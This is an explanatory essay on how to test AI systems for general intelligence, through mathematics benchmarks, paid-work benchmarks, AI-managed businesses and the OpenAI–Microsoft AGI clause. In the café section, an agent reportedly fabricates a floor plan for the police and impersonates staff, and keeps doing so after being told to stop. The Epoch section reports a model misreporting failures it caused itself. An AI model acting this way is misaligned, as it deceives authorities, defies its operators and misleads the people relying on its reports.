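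A test could reasonably require a system, with its earlier work in front of it, to keep producing pieces that differ from one another and still fit the request. Riedl's rules would suit this well. A stranger could set the conditions for twenty stories, and readers who were not told who wrote them could judge whether each story met its conditions and whether it repeated the others. Ordinary adults would do the same task, and the system's stories would need to be only as good as theirs, since the test is for general intelligence, not literary talent.

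## Mathematics: from FrontierMath to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics avoids the main difficulty with jokes and stories because it doesn't need human judges. The problems can also be new. A model can't have memorised the proof of a conjecture that nobody had proved, although its training data may contain most of the ideas the proof needs.

Mathematics also doesn't run out of harder problems. According to The Indian Express' *When machines do math* (2026), the best AI systems' score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, rose from 28 out of 42 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. Once models have mastered an exam, researchers can move on to problems that professionals find hard, and then to ones no person has solved.

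AI companies also care about mathematics because they have made a costly bet that mechanising proof is the key to a more general ability to reason, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. Some mathematicians once thought machines could not solve their hardest problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven of them, the Millennium Prize Problems, which Alain Connes called "totally inaccessible to computers", as reported in Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

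### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, released the benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote several hundred new problems for it, and Epoch kept almost all of them private to reduce the risk that models would be trained on them. Each problem has one definite answer, usually a large number or some other object that a computer can check. The model can write and run short programs while it works, and a script then compares its answer with the correct one. The problems are meant to have less than a 1% chance of being guessed correctly, compared with 25% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

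The script doesn't check how the model reached its answer. A model can sometimes work out a few small cases, spot a pattern and extend it without proving that the pattern continues, as a mathematician would have to. A right answer on FrontierMath therefore doesn't guarantee that the model could have written a proof.

When the benchmark came out, leading models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved under 2% of the problems. Epoch later added Tier 4, a smaller set of research-level problems. Less than two years after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 97.6% on the second version of Tier 4, which is now saturated. Most of OpenAI's published Tier 4 scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 41, so Astra may have missed only one problem.

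OpenAI's access to test data can't explain most of the rise, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on Tier 4, and nobody has reported that Anthropic had the same access.

### How Lean checks a proof

Most theorems don't have a numerical answer, so a script can't mark them this way. Mathematicians check one another's proofs by reading them, which is slow and not always conclusive. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that the way greengrocers stack oranges is the densest possible. After four years, its twelve referees were only "99% sure" of it, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then led a project to check the proof by computer, which took until 2014.

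Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in 2013, is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks proofs written as code. Suppose someone wants to show that two even numbers always add up to an even number. They write the statement in Lean's language, followed by the argument that the numbers are $2m$ and $2n$, and

$$2m + 2n = 2(m + n)$$

Lean's elaborator, a large program, then expands the argument into a complete series of elementary steps, including the use of the rule that allows the 2 to move outside the brackets. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks each step against the rules of logic. If the author had written $2mn$ on the right by mistake, no rule would produce that expression and Lean would reject the proof. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts balance without understanding its business.

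The kernel is itself software and has had bugs, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages. The same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

Lean can check a proof, but not whether the statement it proves is the one people care about. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the motion of fluids. The proof passed Lean's checks. But it concerns a fluid pushed by an outside force, and mathematicians still argue about whether it answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

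### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function:

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p \text{ prime}} \frac{1}{1 - p^{-s}}$$

The sum runs over all positive whole numbers and the product over all primes, so the function links the primes to the whole numbers. These formulas work when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers in a standard way. The extended function equals zero at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part $\tfrac{1}{2}$, which means, roughly, that the primes are as evenly spread as they can be.

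Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, after working on it with the company's model Claude for about six weeks. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about a simpler system that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses differentiation, a technique from calculus that works on expressions such as $x^2$ but not on whole numbers such as 9.

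Alpöge found a substitute, a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested the square root of $X$, a quantity in the argument. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and warns that his account of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

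A written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he released only the Lean code, about 17 million lines of it. Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had listed four questions to ask about any proof said to be verified in Lean. The Lean community answered all four within a day:

1. *Is the statement correct?* Alpöge used the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described that formal statement more than a year before the proof existed, so he could not have bent it to fit his argument.
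2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. *Does it prove exactly that statement?* Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent programs compared it with the theorem that Alpöge had proved. They matched.
4. *Does it exploit a fault in Lean?* Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs of their own that they cannot accept a false one. The joint statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), gives this as its answer to the worry that Lean's logic might be flawed.

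Andrew Sutherland at MIT also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't assume the hypothesis. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one checker took about 28 minutes in his tests and another just over three. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader statement on which many other results depend.

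### A disproof and two translations

In December 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, GeekRadar reported. Topologists often treat two spaces as the same if one can be stretched into the other without tearing. A stricter standard also forbids creases. The conjecture was that any four-dimensional space that matches the four-dimensional sphere by the looser standard also matches it by the stricter one. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match it only by the looser standard, and Lean verified the main result. The original Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003, concerns three-dimensional spaces.

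AI systems have also *formalised* existing proofs, which means translating them into code that Lean can check. Buzzard had planned to spend five years formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. According to Superinteressante, he laughed in April 2026 when someone asked whether AI would help. A few months later, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof in 11 days.

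In October the company Axiom Math announced that its agents had formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. These groups are the building blocks of symmetry, much as primes are of whole numbers. The human proof of the classification fills about 15,000 pages. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports a similar effort on the Stacks Project, a reference work of 7,654 pages that became about 16 million lines of code.

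Formalising a proof takes less originality than finding one, because somebody has already had the ideas. But the agents must fill in every step that mathematicians left out as obvious, and keep thousands of definitions consistent. The work resembles a long engineering project, so it is arguably a better test of whether AI can do ordinary skilled work. The bet between Marcus and Brundage includes a task of this kind.

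### From theorems to general ability

A system can be good enough at mathematics to win an Olympiad medal without being general. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which together scored 28 points at the 2024 Olympiad, were specialised theorem provers. A year later, general language models scored higher while working in ordinary English.

AGI also has to be one system, while the results of 2026 came from several. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes this point about GPT-6 Astra, which formalised and checked the Navier–Stokes proof but did not find it. Astra has made other discoveries, such as helping to show that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous record of 240. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge did not say in his announcement which version of Claude he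 had used. This makes it hard to compare that achievement with any particular model's results elsewhere.

OpenAI's published results allow a rough check of whether models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at other things. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, and Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines scores from several benchmarks.

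| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 57.2% | 61.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 65.0% | 65.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 63.8% | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | – | 60.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 63.6% | 63.1 |

Claude Opus 5 did worst of the five models at mathematics but beat Astra, which did best, on both of the other measures. All five are near the top, however, and a relationship that holds across a wide range of ability can disappear within a narrow one. HumorBench tested a broader range of models in 2025, and those that were good at mathematics also tended to be good at explaining jokes. Mathematics may therefore help distinguish strong models from weak ones without showing which of the strongest is the most general.

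Ability was uneven even within mathematics. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the field's highest honour, argued in August that models could not yet be better than people at every part of the subject, because they work so fast that they would already have produced a great many results (Gowers, 2026). He also noticed that models had used counterexamples to solve almost all of their most famous problems, including the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, which Claude Fable 5 disproved. The Riemann hypothesis has since been solved without a counterexample, while the problem about four-dimensional spheres was solved with one.

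### What a checker does for a machine

The feature that makes mathematics easy to mark also makes it easy to train for. Suppose that a model can prove some theorem in only 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 will work is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

Lean can then pick out the valid proof automatically, using very little compute. If a model writes a brilliant joke 1% of the time, somebody has to read all 500 jokes to find the good ones, because LLM judges are a poor substitute for an audience. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes shows how much searching a company can pay for. It used thousands of agents working in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

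Proof checkers also help in training, because a developer can reward a model for each proof that Lean accepts, across millions of proofs, without paying a human marker. Mathematical skill may therefore improve faster than abilities that are harder to check. Proving a theorem would then be weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person.

The best reply is that a checker can't do the hardest part of research. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it will help prove something else. No developer could have trained a model on proofs of the Riemann hypothesis either, since none exist. To find one, a system would have to choose promising routes, notice when one is failing and borrow ideas from distant fields, which sounds a lot like general reasoning.

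An experiment by Gowers supports this. The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* reports that he gave the model a paper by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, about how large the numbers in certain sets have to be. Rajagopal had proved an exponential bound. In about an hour, the model improved it to a polynomial one by fitting an algebraic structure into a much smaller range of numbers. Rajagopal said the key idea was "completely original" as far as he could tell, and that he would have been proud to find it after a week or two.

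Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, asks in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and still fall short in other respects. The training argument gives one reason, but it shows only that success in mathematics can't settle whether the skill is narrow. A better test would be whether a model that improves at mathematics also improves at work it wasn't trained to do.

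### Solving problems and understanding them

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao published a statement that he and 24 other Fields medallists had signed (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but say AI companies harm mathematics by using those problems as a benchmark. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

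The medallists are defending mathematics rather than defining AGI, but their argument is also about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A famous problem used to be a good measure because solving it required new ideas that other people could then learn and use. Now a company can publish a correct proof that nobody understands. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a signatory, says that being dropped on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it (Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*).

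Gowers agreed with much of the statement but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those, like him, who want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, the other contributor to the *Proofs and Prompts* page, adds that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. By that standard, it is not unusual to rely on a proof one can't follow.

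Whether people understand a proof is also a separate question from whether the model does. A model might understand its proof but explain it badly, or explain it clearly by imitating textbooks. One test could be to have the model teach the method to specialists, then see whether they and the model can use it on a different problem. The Riemann proof may soon allow such a test. Five days after Alpöge's release, somebody posted a 76,000-line version, which also passed Rubinstein's checks. That is still far too long to read comfortably, but it suggests that most of the original 17 million lines were not essential to the argument.

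### Who deserves the credit

The human contribution varied widely. Gowers said his own mathematical contribution to the ChatGPT result was zero, although the model's proof used methods similar to those in Rajagopal's paper. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the construction and wrote it up, and Will Sawin of Princeton then improved the result. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied much of the argument.

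Ideas can also come from people who took no part in the work. Guillen (2026) argues in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that mathematicians should treat a model's new idea as a source of shared pride, since the model learned from the whole community. He points to the fluid equations that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster studied in September. Buckmaster gave considerable credit for that work to earlier ideas by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Human mathematicians also depend on their predecessors, so relying on earlier work doesn't count against a model's intelligence.

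Guidance during the work is more important for a test of AGI, because the result then measures a person and a model together. Neither seems to have been enough alone in the Riemann case. Mathematicians had failed for 167 years without Claude, and many other people had access to Claude models without finding a proof. But Alpöge may also have had more computing power, or a stronger model, than outsiders did. Companies also have an interest in how people divide the credit. The Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles on AI, warns of a "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what AI products can do, The Next Web reports. More than 2,100 mathematicians had signed it when Columbia News reported on it.

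One could measure the model's share by giving the same model and computing budget to several people who know different amounts of mathematics, and by including some runs with no human guidance after the problem is set. FrontierMath comes closer to this, since nobody helps the model between the question and the answer. Even so, the model has help that researchers on an open problem lack, because its question is known to have been solved already.

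## Paid work: tests built from real jobs

Mathematical proofs are all judged by whether they are valid, but the standard for paid work varies from client to client. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the American AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". He argued that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people do for pay, and that we could measure progress by the share of those jobs machines can do acceptably.

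Tests built from real jobs are appealing because nobody has to decide which abilities matter. Someone who designs an intelligence test has to choose between puzzles, essays and sums, but the labour market already contains an enormous variety of tasks that somebody wanted done. Clients also don't need a theory of intelligence to judge the results. They can reject a floor plan because the bathroom is in the wrong place. These tests also address what most people want to know about AI, which is whether it can take over people's work.

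The employment test is very demanding, however, because no single person can do most jobs. An accountant can't usually animate a film or draft a merger agreement, so a system could fail the test and still match a well-educated adult.

### GDPval: experts compare finished work

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval tests single tasks from many occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of America's gross domestic product (GDP). From these they picked 44 well-paid occupations in which people work mostly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, give the example of preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment, using a price list and the World Health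 Organization's standards. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

To grade the results, another expert in the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, usually spending over an hour on each comparison. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rates its work at least as good as the human professional's. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. They could sometimes guess which work came from AI, because Grok's work occasionally included its name.

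Claude Opus 4.1 had the top score, 47.6%, when GDPval launched in autumn 2025. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. In July the podcast host Wiblin reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that graders preferred the human's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. That would make GDPval nearly saturated, but the graders in this later comparison were AI models. OpenAI has since built a successor, GDPval v2, from longer projects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher on it than GPT-6 Astra.

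GDPval's tasks are more clearly specified than most office work, where working out what the boss wants is often a large part of the task. Each request contains everything the model needs to know, and the model can't ask questions or receive feedback. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

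### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses whole projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for clients on the online marketplace Upwork. The researchers paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work and ended up with 240 projects, including product designs, animated advertisements, architectural drawings and music. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost $633, though half had cost $200 or less.

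An AI system receives the brief and any accompanying files, and has to deliver finished work. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
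| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

At launch, Manus completed projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Some systems delivered files that wouldn't open, and one video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The latest figure comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. It adds that systems do best at audio, images, reports and data gathering, but still struggle when many files have to fit together, as in a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side. The runner-up in November, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%.

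Better harnesses explain part of the increase. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that systems in the July tests had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise their work. But the model matters too. With the same kind of setup, GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 only 8.3%, although Fable 5 had a larger budget for each project.

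The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the company Scale AI, also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It had adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, but the judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, more than double their scores from human evaluators. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. One reason for the inflation is that a judge has to open the files and inspect them properly. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. This is also a good reason to be cautious about Fable 5's GDPval score.

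The human verdicts look very reliable, since evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in the original study. But nearly all the work was bad, which makes agreement easy. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about equally often:

$$0.97^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 94\%$$

Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often as the systems' work improves. The best system now passes about two projects in five, so evaluators must be facing many more close decisions. Their agreement on those decisions would be better evidence of how well the test works.

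The automation rate also needs a comparison with people working outside their own field. Each project compares the AI with someone who does that kind of work for a living, but a typical lawyer or nurse, given a day and unfamiliar design software, might well complete fewer than 41.3% of the projects.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, puts tasks of very different sizes on one scale. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR calculates it in four steps:

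1. It collects well-specified tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and records or estimates how long skilled people need for each.
2. It has a model attempt the tasks, usually several times each.
3. It fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. It may finish in minutes, or take longer than a person would.

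When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. According to Wiblin, horizons doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that. By July 2026, the best models often completed tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours. METR could no longer measure their horizons precisely because it had too few tasks that were hard enough.

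A success rate of 50% is convenient for statistics, but few employers would accept it. To see what a higher standard does, suppose that a model has a probability $p$ of completing a task that takes a person time $t$. METR's curve can be written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h_{50}}{t}\right)^{k}$$

Here $h_{50}$ is the horizon at 50%, and $k$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $k = 1$, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so the task has to be a quarter as long. That fits METR's original estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were about an hour at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%. On the same curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have these horizons at stricter standards:

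| Required success rate | Odds of success | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 hours |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 10 minutes |

The drop can be steeper. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%.

Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Unlimited attempts would therefore raise its success rate on these tasks only from half to about two-thirds, even if someone picked out the good attempts.

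The people whom METR times are also new to the software they work on. Wiblin thinks someone who knew the software well might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. If so, an employer comparing a model with its own staff would measure a much shorter time horizon.

The approach assumes that work that takes people longer is harder for AI. That seems to hold for software, and GDPval's first results also showed lower scores on longer tasks. But on the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of transcribing music, which a professional can do quickly but current models can't do well, whereas models finish some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours. So a time horizon measured on software can't be applied to paid work in general.

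### A shop and a café under AI management

Unlike these tests, running a business requires a system to decide what to do next month. The company Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Wiblin describes how both were doing in mid-2026.

The café's agent, Mona, arranged electricity and broadband, and managed two baristas through the messaging service Slack. It sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries. But it sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and it bought 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. It made up a floor plan when applying to the police for outdoor seating. It also posed as an employee of Andon Labs while trying to get an alcohol licence and, when told to stop, tried again under another employee's name. After two months, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000.

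The shop's agent, Luna, handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term strategic planning. After about three months, its balance had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of the rent.

These losses are hard to interpret because many new cafés run by people also fail, and nobody gave a human manager the same premises and budget for comparison. The mistakes are more informative than the financial result, because an owner would probably sack a manager who repeatedly impersonated colleagues, even if the café made money.

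A simulation allows a fairer comparison. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending machine. In mid-2026, the best models finished with around $10,000, up from about $1,000 a year earlier. The benchmark's makers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Wiblin points out that the best strategy is rather odd, and that some newer models earn less because their developers trained them to behave more ethically. A lower profit can therefore come from a change most employers would welcome.

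### Why better scores bring smaller gains in output

Epoch AI, the institute behind FrontierMath, has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average. But if an employee had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for changes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not produce an answer, and reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

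A score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, because somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. A model saves much more work once its output can be used without changes. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the institute's standard for employees.

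Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what checking does to the time saved. Suppose that a professional has a model do a task, reviews the result and redoes the task personally if the work isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the time needed for the review, $w$ the chance that the work is good enough and $H$ the time the professional would need alone. On average $H$ was 404 minutes and $R$ was 109. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes, roughly 90 times less than a person, and its $w$ was 0.39. That gives

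$$T \approx 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

which is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. If $w$ rose to 0.95, the whole process would still be only about three times faster, and the review would take up more than four-fifths of the remaining time. The estimate is somewhat harsh on AI, since it doesn't count the time that companies spend checking people's work.

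Software shows a similar gap on a large scale. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. One simple explanation is that writing code is only part of producing a release. If it took 36% of the time and became 2.8 times faster, while everything else took as long as before, output would rise by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.64 + 0.36/2.8} \approx 1.30$$

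This is an illustration, not their explanation. The extra code may also have gone into larger releases or unfinished projects. Still, a model could become far better at coding without raising the number of releases much further, as long as people have to decide what to build, test it and agree to ship it.

### Are jobs just bundles of tasks?

GDPval leaves out work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge or on communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require teamwork or contact with the client. These gaps support a common objection to economic tests, that a person can do every task on a list and still not be doing the job. An office manager, for example, notices that two colleagues have stopped speaking, remembers what went wrong with last year's supplier, and decides which of ten urgent requests can wait. Brand and Burnham conclude that even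 perfect scores on such benchmarks would not show that AI could replace whole professions. People would spend less time doing the tasks and more time assigning and checking them.

Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* takes OpenAI's economic definition to mean that one would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. In early 2026 he thought AI clearly fell short of this, because it still did badly at anything that took more than a couple of days to manage, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Newer models have narrowed the gap. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, calls Anthropic's latest model "almost" AGI, but only for intellectual tasks done on a computer, which it says are only part of most jobs.

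The objection is weaker for freelance work, where the client often needs only the finished project. Researchers can also test the missing parts, as in the café, by giving an agent colleagues, unclear goals and several months. Employers, meanwhile, can reorganise jobs. A company could give all the routine tasks to AI and keep one person to handle awkward customers, so AI may replace many workers without being able to do any of their jobs completely.

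That last reply is convincing as a prediction about employment but is little help in testing for AGI. Factories have been reorganising work around unintelligent machines, such as the power loom, for two centuries.

### Could many narrow tools do the same work?

A payroll program, a translation system and a robot vacuum cleaner each do work that people were once paid to do. With enough such tools, a society could in principle automate most of its existing jobs without building anything with general intelligence. Statistics on jobs replaced, growth or profit would not show whether the automation involved general intelligence.

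Mazeika and colleagues answer with the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the other work those people went on to learn. They argue that an AI system that could automate all current remote work, without having been fitted too closely to those particular jobs, would probably have many of the same general skills as people and so could take on new jobs as they appeared.

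Both benchmarks partly meet the objection, because they give one model tasks from many fields. But a model may hand some of those tasks to specialised programs. Brand and Burnham note that in one early version of the Remote Labor Index harness, a separate Google model made the videos, so the score partly measured Google's model. Using such programs need not disqualify a system, since people use tools too, but choosing the right tool is a different ability from making a video.

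The condition about fitting too closely is harder to check. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private, so companies can't easily train on the answers. But a company can still train on thousands of similar logos and floor plans, and has a strong commercial reason to. Todd adds that an AI system could transform the economy without being general, for example by being excellent at scientific research and poor at most other jobs.

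Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that could learn and be taught any of thousands of jobs, and did not want researchers to pass his test by building a separate program for each occupation. A test closer to his idea would use a job that no developer had trained a system to do, such as running the office of a new organisation with unusual procedures. Researchers would give one system and several new hires the same explanations and corrections, and record how long each took to become useful.

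## Profit as the definition: the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Tests of paid work need someone to judge the work. Counting the money a system makes avoids this, because customers have already decided what its work is worth to them. OpenAI and Microsoft took this idea furthest. For almost seven years, the arrival of AGI had legal consequences under their contracts, and for part of that time the definition of AGI reportedly included a dollar amount.

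### What a declaration of AGI would have changed

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's rights stopped at AGI, so OpenAI could have kept its most valuable technology from its main commercial partner by declaring that AGI had arrived. According to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, journalists reported at the time that the decision lay with the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

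The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The 36-page document defines AGI in almost the same words as the charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

Those words work better as a statement of purpose than as a term in a contract. Suppose that AI outperforms people at work that accounts for $60 of every $100 employers spend on labour. That is most economically valuable work. Competition then cuts the price of that work by 90%, while the amount of work stays the same. Employers now spend $6 on it and $40 on everything else, so its share of the total is

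$$\frac{6}{6 + 40} \approx 13\%$$

The AI is as capable as before, but whether it meets the definition depends on the choice of old or new prices, which the charter doesn't specify.

Some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed by Futurism. Microsoft accepted it anyway because it was so far behind in AI. According to the same reporting, OpenAI executives discussed whether they could declare AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is only one occupation, so this would have greatly stretched the charter's wording. Neither company was a good judge of whether AGI had been reached, because a declaration would have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense.

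### The $100 billion threshold

Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Information based this on documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and the agreement itself was not public at the time.

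Later accounts of the report differ on how the profit condition related to the charter. Kahn describes it as the definition of AGI in the 2023 contract, while The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an addition to the older wording about outperforming people. On The Decoder's reading, a hugely profitable but narrow product would not have counted as AGI.

The $100 billion figure came from OpenAI's cap on investors' profits, and was roughly the total that its earliest investors could claim. Tying AGI to that sum presumably stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI before it could pay them in full. That is a sensible aim for an investor, but it is unrelated to human ability. If the cap had been half as high, the same system would have counted as AGI after earning $50 billion.

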